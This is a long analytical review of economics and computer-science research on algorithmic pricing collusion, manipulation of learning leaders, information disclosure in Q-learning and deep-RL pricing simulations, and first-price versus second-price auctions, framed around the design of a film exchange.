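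A simple method achieves the best possible rate. The leader removes the part of each observed action that its own estimate caused, averages what is left and rescales the average. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's budget. But the follower knows the learning method throughout, so the result doesn't show how much a leader would gain by keeping the method secret.

Manipulation can even help the leader, but only slightly. In the worked case, if the leader uses a crude method based only on the latest observation, its average estimate is about 46% of the true type. The follower wants a higher estimate, so its manipulation moves the estimate closer to the truth. By the paper's formula, the manipulation budget that is best for the leader lowers its long-run regret by about 0.3%, while a budget of 0.01 per round raises it by nearly 6%.

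### When an announced plan lets the leader learn

In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ask whether a leader can learn anything useful from a follower that plans ahead as carefully as the leader does. The leader reveals what it will do after every possible sequence of replies and cannot depart from this plan. They compare this plan with the best fixed strategy, repeated every round.

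When a seller faces one buyer who is as patient as the seller, no announced pricing plan beats the best fixed price. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem. Suppose the buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability, and the value never changes. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. If the seller instead announces that it will start at 96 and drop to 35 after a refusal, then over two rounds a buyer with a value of 96 gains nothing by accepting the first price and 61 by waiting, so it refuses. The seller earns nothing in the first round and an average of 23.3 in the second, or about 11.7 per round.

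The theorem fails after a small change to the market that limits the seller to prices of 22, 40 and 61. The seller's best fixed strategy then earns 23.3 per round, while a plan that starts at 61 and falls to an average price of 35 after a refusal earns 26.2. Under this plan, the buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 in each round by accepting, or 70 in total, compared with 61 by waiting, so it accepts and reveals its type. The seller still earns less than the 32 it could get if it could charge 96.

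More generally, a leader can benefit from learning if some group of follower types replies to the best fixed strategy differently from every other type, and the leader wants to treat that group differently. The leader then plays the fixed strategy until the last round and switches only if the follower has always replied like a member of the group. A follower of another type would have to give replies that lower its own payoff in every earlier round to imitate the group, so imitation isn't worthwhile when the game is long enough.

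Albert and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how payoffs are generated, the chance of finding such a group approaches one as the number of types grows. They argue that pricing is an anomaly among Stackelberg games. That may be right, but it offers limited reassurance to a market designer, who is dealing with pricing and with payoffs that aren't random.

The announcement matters because it works as a promise. In another example, the leader earns 5.375 per round with a plan and about 5.17 with the best fixed strategy. The leader would also average about 5.17 if it knew the follower's type in advance and used a fixed strategy for each type. The plan does better because one type accepts a loss of 1 in the first round in return for better treatment in the second. Without a binding promise, followers have reason to hide what they know. Economists call a version of this the ratchet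 effect, in which a worker produces less than they could to avoid a tougher target next year.

These results are consistent with the regret bounds, because a leader can learn enough to beat its best fixed strategy and still do worse than a leader that knew the follower's type from the start.

### Pricing rules that rivals can read

Leaders can also take advantage of followers that learn. The easiest way is to play the Stackelberg strategy in every round. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that any no-regret follower then ends up playing the Stackelberg reply, because a fixed opponent is easy to learn against. A platform trained as a Stackelberg leader depends on followers adapting in roughly this way. The paper calls a learning algorithm "manipulable" if there is a game in which some leader strategy earns persistently more than the Stackelberg payoff.

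A subtler option for a rival seller is to commit to a visible rule for changing its price. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models sellers that commit to pricing algorithms but can revise them at random times. Competitors may discover an algorithm while the seller is still committed to it.

His two-day example has two firms and two prices. Each firm earns 2 per day if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1 charges the low price on day one. On day two it copies firm 2's day-one price, unless it revises its rule overnight, which happens with probability μ.

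If firm 2 charges the low price on day one, it earns at most 2 + 2μ over both days. If it charges the high price on day one and undercuts on day two, it earns at least 3 − 2μ. The second plan is better when μ is below 1/4. Firm 2 thus raises its price because it can read firm 1's rule. It would have no reason to do so if it saw only firm 1's low price on day one.

In the full model, Salcedo proves that the firms' joint long-run profits are close to the monopoly level in every equilibrium if customers arrive often enough and firms revise their algorithms rarely enough. The second condition is demanding. *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) measures it with an effective discount factor, the weight a seller puts on what happens after the next revision. Salcedo's result applies as this factor approaches zero. At an interest rate of 5% a year, revising the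 algorithm once every 20 years gives a factor of 0.5, and revising it five times a year gives a factor of about 0.99.

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, offer a different argument that allows sellers to revise their algorithms frequently. Each seller's algorithm sets its price as a function of its rival's current price. Suppose that seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B can switch to tit-for-tat, which copies A's price, without losing profit, because it will still charge the competitive price for now. When A next revises its algorithm, it can see that B would match a higher price. A therefore adopts tit-for-tat too, starting from the monopoly price, and both sellers keep charging that price.

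Lamba and Zhuk show that when sellers can choose among more than two prices, neither ends up with less than the competitive profit and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. They assume that sellers consider only the rival's current algorithm when choosing their own. If sellers can also respond to past algorithms, competitive pricing can survive frequent revisions. Lamba and Zhuk reject this outcome as unrealistic because it requires very contrived sequences of algorithms. This seems reasonable, but their claim that some collusion is "inevitable" therefore depends on which equilibria they allow.

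In their model, a seller can discover its rival's pricing rule even if the rule is not published. It tries each possible price and watches the reply, which takes at most as many price changes as there are prices. With 15 prices, this would take 15 minutes if the software reacts every minute, and about two weeks in the film exchange, where the large seller posts once a day. Once prices are public, keeping the source code secret therefore does little to conceal a simple rule. A rule that depends on a long history would be much harder to discover.

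Lamba and Zhuk's sellers understand the game and plan ahead, while reinforcement learners have to discover the value of matching. Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* studies two firms that both start with fixed rules before one switches to a learning algorithm. In both theory and simulation, the switch leaves each firm's price the same or higher. Prices can therefore rise even when the learner's rival follows a predictable rule and neither learns nor plans.

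### High prices without threats

Tit-for-tat contains an implicit threat, since a seller that cuts its price can expect its rival to follow. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can rise without such a threat. In its model, one seller leads by committing to a no-regret algorithm, and a rival seller then looks for a pricing policy that earns well against it. Neither seller has any costs, and a single buyer takes the cheaper offer at any price up to 1, so competition would normally drive the price close to zero.

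Suppose the second seller picks a price between 0 and 1 at random each day and ignores what the first one does. If the first seller charges p, it makes a sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the no-regret algorithm learns to charge about 0.5. The buyer then pays 0.375 on average, of which the first seller earns 0.25 and the second 0.125.

The second seller can do better by choosing the odds carefully. With continuous prices, the best pattern is one in which the chance of charging more than p is

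1 / (e × p), for p between 1/e and 1

where e is about 2.72, so 1/e is about 0.37. The second seller charges the full price of 1 on the remaining 37% of days. Whatever price the first seller picks in this range, it earns p × 1/(e × p), or 0.37. Since it has nothing to lose by charging more, a tiny adjustment to the odds is enough to make it settle just below 1. It makes a sale on the days when the second seller charges 1, and the second seller undercuts it on the others. Both earn about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed almost the same average price for markets with up to 200 possible prices.

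Monopoly profit would be 0.5 per seller, so the collusion index is about 0.74 even though neither seller punishes the other. The second seller's prices don't depend on the past, so it wouldn't react if a researcher forced the first seller to cut its price, and the usual test for collusion would find nothing.

The first seller committed first, but it is the follower in daily pricing. The second seller fixes a pattern, and the first seller's algorithm adapts to it. This is hard to call manipulation, because the algorithm learns its rival's behavior accurately and earns far more than it would under competition.

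The first seller benefits under any policy that earns the second seller a good profit. If the second earns c per day on average, it must charge at least c/2 on a sizable fraction of days. The first could have charged c/2 every day and sold on those days, so its no-regret algorithm must earn nearly as much as that fixed price would have.

The proven guarantees are much weaker than the 0.74 figure. The theorem covers any second seller that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, but the proof guarantees that seller only about 1% of the monopoly profit. The high price comes from calculating the best fixed pattern, which doesn't show whether a learning agent would find something close to it.

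Neither seller has much reason to change. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for the case where the first seller uses a stricter kind of algorithm, called "no-swap-regret". Such an algorithm couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging 0.6 whenever it had charged 0.4. The second seller's best possible policy against it is very close to a fixed random pattern, and the algorithm is already doing about as well as it can against a fixed pattern.

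When both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, however, prices become competitive. The same happens when both use "mean-based" algorithms, which favour whichever price would have done best against the rival's average past behaviour. But the proof for mean-based algorithms doesn't guarantee competitive prices within any useful period, because its upper bound on the time needed includes a factor of 20^60 for just 20 possible prices.

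This complicates the case for showing agents their rivals' prices. Asker and colleagues' synchronous learners used those prices to work out what a price cut would have earned, and competition improved. A no-regret algorithm can make the same calculation and still charge a high price, because a high price is a good reply to a rival that often charges a lot. Hiding the prices may not help, since some no-regret algorithms need to know only their own earnings.

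Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether to call this collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Jason Hartline says "collusion is a two-way thing" and that a single player must be able to avoid it. He would allow only no-swap-regret algorithms, and he and his colleagues have devised a way to check for this property without seeing the code. His rule would exclude the second seller's random pricing. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, is less sure what to prohibit, since a seller that ignores its rivals may simply be unsophisticated. Hartline's proposal addresses the source of the high prices, but regulators would have to apply it to every seller, including those that set prices by hand.

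### Publishing a price, a rule or a payoff

The effect of openness depends on what a participant can do with the information:

| What the other side knows | What it can do | Results that depend on this |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or actions | Learn a good reply, and infer a simple pricing rule by testing it | Xu; Arunachaleswaran and colleagues; the testing step in Lamba and Zhuk |
| The rule or plan | Raise its price in the expectation that the leader will match it, respond to promised rewards, or plan how to distort the leader's estimates | Salcedo; Lamba and Zhuk; Albert and colleagues; *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* |
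| The leader's payoffs | Choose replies that make the leader's preferred action look unprofitable | *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* |

The film exchange could reasonably publish the large seller's price but keep the seller's costs and profits private, since those would help a rival mislead the seller's software. The pricing rule is harder to keep private, because the agents can infer a simple rule from the prices. Publishing a rule is also riskier when it belongs to a seller that gains from high prices than when it belongs to a platform trying to lower them. A platform that updates its rule by learning from sellers' behaviour would still have to worry about sellers distorting that behaviour.

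## Pricing experiments that show or hide information

Simulations can measure how much learning sellers collude in simple markets, by training the same kind of agent with more or less information.

Most of these experiments build on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Calvano and colleagues trained two Q-learning sellers that see each other's last price. The sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each period, they simultaneously choose from 15 possible prices. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. After training, the average collusion index was 0.85.

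After the rival responded to a forced price cut, both prices climbed back gradually. This mild punishment is enough to make a price cut unprofitable in this market. Under its demand formula, each seller earns 0.337 per period if both charge the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.66 earns 0.412 for one period, a gain of about 0.07. If both then charge the competitive price, each earns 0.223, so one period at that price costs each seller about 0.11.

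This baseline does not show how much the agents rely on seeing each other's prices. Later experiments test this by removing, delaying or replacing that information.

### Hiding what rivals did

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano and colleagues let agents see only the last market price. Two sellers choose how much to produce, and the price is the level of demand, either 290 or 310, minus their total output. Each produces 100 under competition and 75 under perfect collusion. If a seller produces 75 and the price is 140, either demand was 290 and the rival also produced 75, or demand was 310 and the rival overproduced at 95. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way.

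They ran the market with and without demand changes, and with the agents seeing either both past outputs or only the past price. The average collusion indices were:

| What agents see | Constant demand | Changing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' past outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Only the past price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

With constant demand, agents that saw only the price colluded more. The price revealed total output exactly, and the agents had to fill a table of 555 entries instead of 3,375, so each entry got more random trials. Calvano and colleagues suggest that simpler strategies may also be easier to coordinate.

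The paper compares the two rows to separate the effect of noise from the effect of table size. Changing demand lowered the index by 0.13 when agents saw only the price and by 0.04 when they saw outputs, so the paper attributes the difference, about 0.09, to poor monitoring. With five demand levels between 250 and 350, the same calculation gives about 0.18, but the agents still reached an index of 0.72.

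The plain comparison in the last column may be more useful to an exchange designer, because hiding information has both effects at once. In this market, hiding outputs lowered the index by less than 0.04.

The agents also learned to end a price war without tracking when it began. On average, an agent produces more after a low price, but not enough to keep the price that low. The price rises a little, the agents react less strongly the next time, and output gradually returns to the collusive level. Adding sellers weakened collusion only moderately, to 0.73 with three and 0.67 with four, the number of sellers in the film exchange.

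*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) compared sellers that saw every price with sellers that saw only their own price and cost. The three or five sellers in each market used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Each ran either PPO, which adjusts a pricing policy directly, or DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

Prices rose well above the competitive level in both versions. Profit gains were slightly lower when rivals' prices were hidden, but the agents developed similar sawtooth patterns, with prices climbing and then dropping. Schlechtinger and colleagues explain that each agent still gets some information about its rivals' prices because its profit depends on them. But the agent uses that information only during learning. When choosing a price, an agent in the second version had no input that depended on its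 rivals, so it could not retaliate, and learned punishment cannot explain the high prices in that version.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because each setting had only five runs and the comparison may partly reflect the choice of learning method. The 60 runs with visible prices cover both methods, but the 30 with hidden prices are enough for only one method at each setting.

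The collusion index also went above 1 in some cases, which should be impossible if the monopoly benchmark is right. The agents had partly learned to exploit the simulated buyers. When buyers sometimes chose a more expensive seller, one seller charging 1.01 and two charging 1.75 could earn 25.6 together, more than the 25 a monopolist would earn at the benchmark price of 1.50.

### Seeing a rival's standing price

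The film exchange's agents choose after the large seller has posted its price, whereas the sellers in these experiments all move at once. Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) is closer to the exchange because its two sellers take turns setting prices, each of which stays fixed for two periods. The seller whose turn it is sees its rival's current price, so each seller follows in one period and leads in the next. Klein found that Q-learning agents consistently earned more than the competitive benchmark.

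Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), reran this design and varied what one seller could remember. The sellers have no costs, offer identical goods and choose among seven prices from 0 to 1. The cheaper seller sells 1 − p units at price p. Because a price stays in place while the rival replies, each learning update counts the profit from two periods before adding the value of the next state.

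The monopoly price is 0.5, which earns each seller 0.125 per period. The competitive benchmark is a profit of 0.061, from a price cycle in which the sellers undercut each other until one jumps back up. In 1,000 runs of each version, the agents settled on these outcomes:

| Final outcome | Both see the rival's last price | One seller sees nothing | One seller also remembers its own last price |
|---|---|---|---|
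| Price of 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Price of 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Monopoly price of 1/2 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Price of 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

The profits that Siegieda reports imply an average collusion index of about 0.75 when both sellers see the standing price and over 0.8 when one seller has a longer memory than the other. When one seller sees nothing, the index falls to 0.31, a loss of more than half of the collusive profit.

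Siegieda reads the results differently, as evidence that unequal memories stabilise collusion. That reading fits the version with a longer memory. In the version with a blind seller, prices were stable but mostly low. Siegieda ranks these prices above the baseline, but the paper's figures give an average of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 when both sellers could see. Siegieda also counts a price of 1/6 as slightly collusive because it earns a profit of 0.069, just above the benchmark. But 1/6 is an ordinary one-period equilibrium, since a seller could undercut it only by charging zero.

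Prices were probably low because a blind seller has to charge one price whatever happens, and its rival can see that price and undercut it on the next turn. Schlechtinger and colleagues blinded every seller, so none could see a rival's price and undercut it. An exchange that hides prices from only some agents could therefore get more competition than one that hides them from everyone, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

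A longer memory can also shift profit from one seller to the other. In the 5% of runs that ended in a cycle, the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 per period and its rival earned 0.059.

### Late prices and separate timing

An exchange could also publish prices late. Murthy and Pandey (2026) tested this in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, using two deep-learning sellers that can choose any price between 0 and 2. "Asynchronous" means that the sellers change their prices at different times. The market is the same as Calvano and colleagues' except that production is free, which lowers both the competitive and monopoly prices by 1, to about 0.47 and 0.92.

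When both sellers repriced together, every half unit of time, the index was 0.69. It fell to 0.36 when each repriced at its own random times, about once per unit, even though each still saw the other's current price. Adding a delay lowered it further, to 0.32 with half a unit, 0.28 with one unit (the lowest in the main comparison), and 0.30 with two. In a wider set of tests with only three runs each, the lowest stable result was 0.21.

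Murthy and Pandey calculate their index from prices, not profits. If both sellers charged the average price, the profit-based index used elsewhere would be about 0.88 when they repriced together, 0.54 when they repriced at separate times and 0.43 with a delay of one unit. The drop is still large, but the remaining collusion is more serious than it appears from the price-based figure of 0.28.

Murthy and Pandey suggest that a seller repricing at the same time as its rival can quickly see a price rise and raise its own price in return. With separate timing, the rival may have moved again before the seller responds, and a delay makes the seller's information even older. This is plausible, but they did not force a price cut to test whether the agents had learned to punish one. The agents also had only 300 training episodes, and Murthy and Pandey accept that longer training might lead to collusion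 despite the delay.

The evidence that delay itself matters is weak. Repricing at separate times accounts for about four-fifths of the fall from 0.69 to 0.28. The results with and without a delay differ by about as much as individual runs did, with only five runs of each. The statistical tests compare each condition with simultaneous repricing, so they do not establish that delay had any effect of its own. When sellers repriced five times per unit, learning broke down in two of five runs and prices spiralled above the monopoly level because of this software failure, not collusion.

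Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied timing and information separately, using Q-learning. Whenever one seller reprices, the other does so at the same moment with probability *q*. At *q* = 1 they always move together, and at *q* = 0 their timing is independent. The agents see one of the following:

- nothing about the rival
- the rival's average price since the agent last moved
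- the rival's current price

To look for punishment, they compare each trained agent's response to a price cut with the responses of untrained agents.

Agents that saw nothing colluded only when they mostly moved at the same time. This supports the "spontaneous coupling" explanation of high prices, which depends on both sellers trying a high price together. Agents that saw only the average also needed closely matched timing to collude. Agents that saw the current price kept colluding even when their timing was independent.

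That last result conflicts with the sharp drop that Murthy and Pandey found when sellers could see current prices. The two studies used different learning methods and different amounts of training, and either difference could explain the conflict. For the film exchange, Conjeaud and colleagues' results give some support for publishing an average of the large seller's recent prices instead of today's price. The exchange would also have to stop its agents from moving in step, which the fixed daily schedule currently encourages.

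### Showing agents the state of demand

All these experiments change what sellers know about each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) leaves past prices visible and also shows the agents whether demand is high or low before they set a price. The market is the same as in the worked example of disclosure.

At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common result was a single price for both states, which appeared in 49% of 1,000 runs, although in theory patient sellers should charge more in a boom. That price averaged 2.66 and earned each seller 6.92 per period, about 81% of its share of the monopoly profit. Forcing one seller to make the smallest possible price cut was profitable only 17% of the time in a slump and 31% in a boom.

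The agents seem to charge a single price because their memory includes last period's prices but not last period's demand, so they cannot distinguish a normal boom price from a price cut. When Ye added past demand to their memory and gave them longer to experiment, 57% of runs had higher prices in booms.

Less patient agents behaved more as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of booms predicts. At a discount factor of 0.76, 49% of runs ended with lower prices in booms, averaging 1.05 compared with 2.11 in slumps. But the theory predicts this pattern only at discount factors below about 0.58. Although the prices resembled those of a cartel limiting the temptation to cheat, more than half of the forced price cuts were profitable, so the agents were not deterring cheating effectively.

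Ye also varied how many sellers could see demand. The table gives each seller's profit under the most common pricing pattern, not its average profit over all runs.

| Who sees current demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| One seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |

At 0.76, profits were 43% lower when only one seller saw demand than when both did. If the informed seller lowers its price in a boom, its rival sees only a price cut and responds with low prices. The informed seller ends up charging the same low price in every demand state and earns no more than its rival. Ye's uninformed agents did not learn to treat the other seller's price as a sign of demand, unlike the follower in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of price leadership.

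These payoffs also make the choice of software a coordination problem, because each seller does best by matching its rival's choice to use or ignore demand data. Ye says sellers do better when both use the data, but the table shows that they earn slightly more when neither does.

### The profit reversal

Wang and Ye's agents remember the previous demand signal as well as the previous prices. In the simulations, full disclosure raised profits at low discount factors and lowered them at high ones, the reverse of the theoretical prediction. The same reversal appeared when the products were differentiated instead of identical.

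The experiments also tested upper censorship, with nine probabilities of revealing a slump, from 0.1 to 0.9. At every discount factor, the best of these probabilities earned sellers more than full disclosure did, which partly agrees with the theory. But the best probability rose with patience at low discount factors and fell at high ones, where the theory recommends revealing everything. A provider that used the theoretical formula could therefore choose a poor disclosure rule for learning agents.

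Wang and Ye conclude that Q-learning responds to information in a fundamentally different way than sellers in equilibrium models do. They warn that restricting information could strengthen collusion among patient agents, and suggest that regulators choose what to reveal instead of simply withholding data.

The cause of the reversal is less certain because agents have a larger table to learn under full disclosure. Incomplete learning could in principle explain both halves of the reversal, since poorly trained agents might fail to find collusion when patient and competition when impatient.

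Giving agents a meaningless signal would be a useful check, because it enlarges the table without adding information. *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (Xu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) reports such a test in a different market, with sellers that do not remember past prices. Every buyer was willing to pay exactly 10, so the signals carried no information about buyers. As the number of possible signals rose from one to four, the collusion index fell from 0.60 to 0.39.

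They attribute the fall to how competition after one signal affects what agents learn after another. Less experimentation per table entry could also have caused it. Either way, the result suggests full disclosure could lower patient agents' profits even if knowing demand had no value to them.

The policy conclusion also goes beyond what the experiment tested. Wang and Ye relate their findings to US proposals to restrict the use of competitors' private data, but their provider reveals only demand, and sellers can see each other's past prices under every disclosure rule. The reversal is a reason to test demand forecasts before publishing or banning them, but it does not show what would happen if sellers lost access to rivals' data.

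### A better-informed seller that baits its rival

Manipulation is much harder to find in these experiments than collusion. The clearest possible case comes from the main study by Xu and colleagues, in which one seller knows more about buyers than the other. One buyer arrives each period, and the most that buyer will pay is a whole number from 5 to 20, each equally likely. The seller with the lower price makes the sale if that price is within the buyer's limit. In the most unequal version, one seller sees each buyer's limit, while the other sees nothing about buyers and has to charge them all the same price.

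Xu and colleagues call the informed seller's strategy "Bait-and-Restrained-Exploit". In one run, it charged more than its rival to buyers worth 15, 18, 19 and 20, giving up those sales. The other prices in this example are hypothetical, but they show how the strategy works:

1. The uninformed seller charges 12. The informed seller charges even more to the four buyer types worth 15, 18, 19 and 20. The uninformed seller wins these buyers and earns 12 × 4/16 = 3 per period on average, so it learns that a high price pays. This is the bait.
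2. The informed seller charges only 8 to every other buyer who can afford it. It could charge some of them nearly 12 and still win the sale, so it is deliberately leaving money behind. This is the restrained part.
3. The uninformed seller tries 11. It still wins only the same four types, because 11 is well above 8, and its average profit falls to 2.75. It learns that cutting its price does not pay.
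4. If the informed seller had charged just under 12 where it could, a price of 11 would have won at least nine types and earned over 6. The low price of 8 prevents the uninformed seller from discovering this kind of gain.

The protection works only against small cuts. A price just under 8 would win 13 of the 16 types and earn almost 6.5, more than twice the original profit. This is consistent with the same paper's proof that neither seller makes a profit in any equilibrium of the one-period game. The uninformed agent keeps its price high because it has not learned to make the deeper cut.

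The pattern was common across 1,000 runs and weakened as the information gap narrowed. The informed seller usually gave up high-value buyers and kept low-value ones. It had to hold its price down for every buyer it kept, so a high-value buyer was worth little more to it than a low-value one.

This fits the definition of manipulation in one important respect, because the uninformed seller learns to keep its price high from sales that its rival gave up. But the informed seller is also a simple Q-learner with no memory of past prices, so it cannot have planned the deception. Xu and colleagues describe it as teaching or tricking its rival, but the evidence shows only that two agents learning together reached prices with this effect.

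It is also unclear how much the informed seller gained. The two sellers usually earned about the same, and the uninformed one earned more when the information gap was largest. The natural test would be a comparison with an informed seller that always charges its best price for the current period, but there is none.

Giving both sellers the data produced the least collusion. The index was 0.74 when neither knew anything about the buyer, 0.34 when only one did and 0.26 when both knew exactly what the buyer would pay. These figures use different monopoly benchmarks, because a monopolist with better data could earn more. Total profit follows the same order, at roughly 5, 4 and 3 per period.

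Experimentation again complicates the comparison. Each table entry got about 1,600 random trials when sellers had no data and about 100 when they had exact data. Calvano and colleagues found in their study of noisy prices that more experimentation tended to increase collusion, so this difference may exaggerate the benefit of sharing data. With that caution, the results favour giving buyer data to every seller rather than to only one.

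### Learning time and identical software

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue that Q-learning is too slow to threaten real markets, and that the experiments assume competitors use identical algorithms. Both objections apply to most of these results.

Ye's agents took 2.3 million periods on average to settle. That is more than four years if they reprice every minute, and over 6,000 years on the film exchange, where they reprice once a day. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise calls real-time Q-learning impractical in actual markets.

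Calvano and colleagues reply that agents start colluding long before their behaviour settles, and that firms can train them in a simulation first. To test the second point, they paired trained agents with new partners and turned off random experimentation. The collusion index fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, then rose above 0.60 within a few thousand periods.

This answers the objection only for fast markets. Three thousand periods take about two days at one price a minute, but over eight years at one price a day. The new partners had also trained in the same market with the same algorithm. Conjeaud and colleagues note that a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning agents did not collude when they operated in a different market from the one they trained in.

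The assumption of identical software is realistic in some markets. Schlechtinger and colleagues expect online sellers to use similar programs because one product is likely to lead the market, but they did not test PPO agents against DQN agents. In Siegieda's and Ye's experiments, agents used the same learning method but saw different information. Those differences sometimes reduced collusion sharply, while a longer memory increased it.

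A bigger problem for the collusion results is that sellers could use other learning methods. Den Boer and colleagues found that simpler algorithms could exploit Q-learning agents and make prices more competitive. A 2024 study by Abada and colleagues found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding. If so, a seller using Q-learning would have a good reason to switch, unless every seller bought its software from the same supplier and never compared the alternatives.

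However, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* points out that a firm could directly program the kind of collusive rule the algorithm learned. Such a rule charges a high price only after certain previous prices and otherwise returns to the competitive price. It needs no training, but it requires data on rivals' past prices.

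## Auction experiments that reveal the winning bid

In an auction, bidders collude by bidding too little rather than charging too much. The leader is the platform, which runs the auction and decides what to tell bidders afterwards. Low bids reduce its revenue, so, unlike a cartel's data provider, it wants bidders to compete.

Most of this research concerns online advertising, where software bids for the chance to show an ad. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so each bidder has to work out how far below its value it can bid and still win.

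*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compared the two formats using two Q-learning bidders. Both bidders valued the item at 1 and chose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. They kept no record of past auctions and learned only from their own results. The experiment ran each format 1,000 times, with up to a million auctions per run.

In a single auction, competition should push both bidders to 0.95 under either format. Average revenue did end at 0.95 in the second-price auctions, but it was only 0.24 in the first-price auctions. If full collusion means that both bid 0.05, the collusion index in the first-price auctions is (0.95 − 0.24) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.79.

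The theory of repeated games doesn't predict this gap. If bidders could see each other's bids and threaten to compete forever after a deviation, they could both keep bidding 0.05 at any discount factor above about 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. These bidders have no memory, though, so they can't carry out threats.

### How bids fall back

Suppose that both bidders have settled on 0.30 in a first-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe a cycle like this:

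1. Each bidder wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average.
2. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it switches to the higher bid.
3. The other now always loses at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls until it tries others, and eventually it matches 0.35.
4. Both win half the time again but earn only 0.325. Their estimates for 0.35 fall, while their estimates for 0.30 stay the same because neither is using that bid.
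5. Eventually 0.30 looks better again and they go back to it. If they do so at about the same time, the lower bid pays off and the cycle can restart.

The bidders err in the fourth step by relying on an old estimate of how well a bid of 0.30 does. That bid did well only because the rival was also bidding 0.30.

In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by lowering its bid to just above the loser's, so the two end up bidding low. In a second-price auction, a bidder that beats 0.30 with a bid of 0.60 pays 0.30, the same as if it had bid 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid. When the loser catches up, both bids are high.

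Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to rule out other explanations for the gap between first-price and second-price auctions. Bidders also competed fully when the winner paid a blend of the two bids that was mostly the losing bid. A high bid is not always best in that format, so the gap does not arise just because second-price auctions are simpler, with a high bid being best whatever the rival does. The gap also remained when bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids, so it mattered little that fewer of the possible higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction. However, when the bidders' exploration rule favoured low bids, bids ended up below the competitive level in both formats.

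The low bids also persist when bidders keep experimenting, whereas the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe for sellers depends on experimentation dying out. In a run of 100 million first-price auctions with constant experimentation, the bidders moved between pairs of low bids throughout.

The bidders rarely reached 0.05 because they abandoned it early, when it hardly ever beat a rival still bidding at random. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, a bid of 0.05 could beat a random rival almost 30% of the time, and the bidders colluded at the lowest bids more often. A minimum price of 0.20 partly works the same way. It rules out the lowest winning bids, but it also gives bidders several ways to sit out an auction, which helps them coordinate just above the minimum. A third bidder made collusion harder at a discount factor of 0.99, but not at 0.999.

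### One update with and without the disclosure

If the platform tells every bidder after each auction the lowest bid that would have won, the loser learns the winner's bid and the winner learns the highest losing bid. Each bidder also knows its own value, so it can calculate what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned and update all its estimates at the same time.

In this example, a bidder is at the fourth step of the cycle, and both sides bid 0.35. The learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, but the starting estimates are made up. The bidder's highest estimate is 35.2, so the future part of every update is 0.99 × 35.2 = 34.848. A tie counts as winning half the time.

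| Bid | Profit against a rival bidding 0.35 | Estimate before | After, without disclosure | After, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 35.000 | 35.000 | 34.992 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 35.200 | 35.199 | 35.199 |
| 0.40 | 0.600 | 34.800 | 34.800 | 34.832 |

For a bid of 0.30 with disclosure, the calculation is 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × (0 + 34.848) = 34.992.

Without disclosure, only the estimate for 0.35 changes. It drops slightly in each auction, and after about 150 auctions it falls below 35, so the bidder goes back to 0.30. With disclosure, the estimate for 0.30 starts falling immediately because that bid would have lost. The estimate for 0.40 rises and overtakes the one for 0.35 after 18 auctions if the rival doesn't change its bid. The bidder therefore raises its bid, and the rival soon has the same reason to raise its own.

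The future part of the update is the same for every bid, so the bids' ranking depends only on their profit against the rival's recent bids. The bidder colludes poorly because it doesn't consider that its rival will respond to being outbid, which Banchio and Skrzypacz describe as a kind of shortsightedness.

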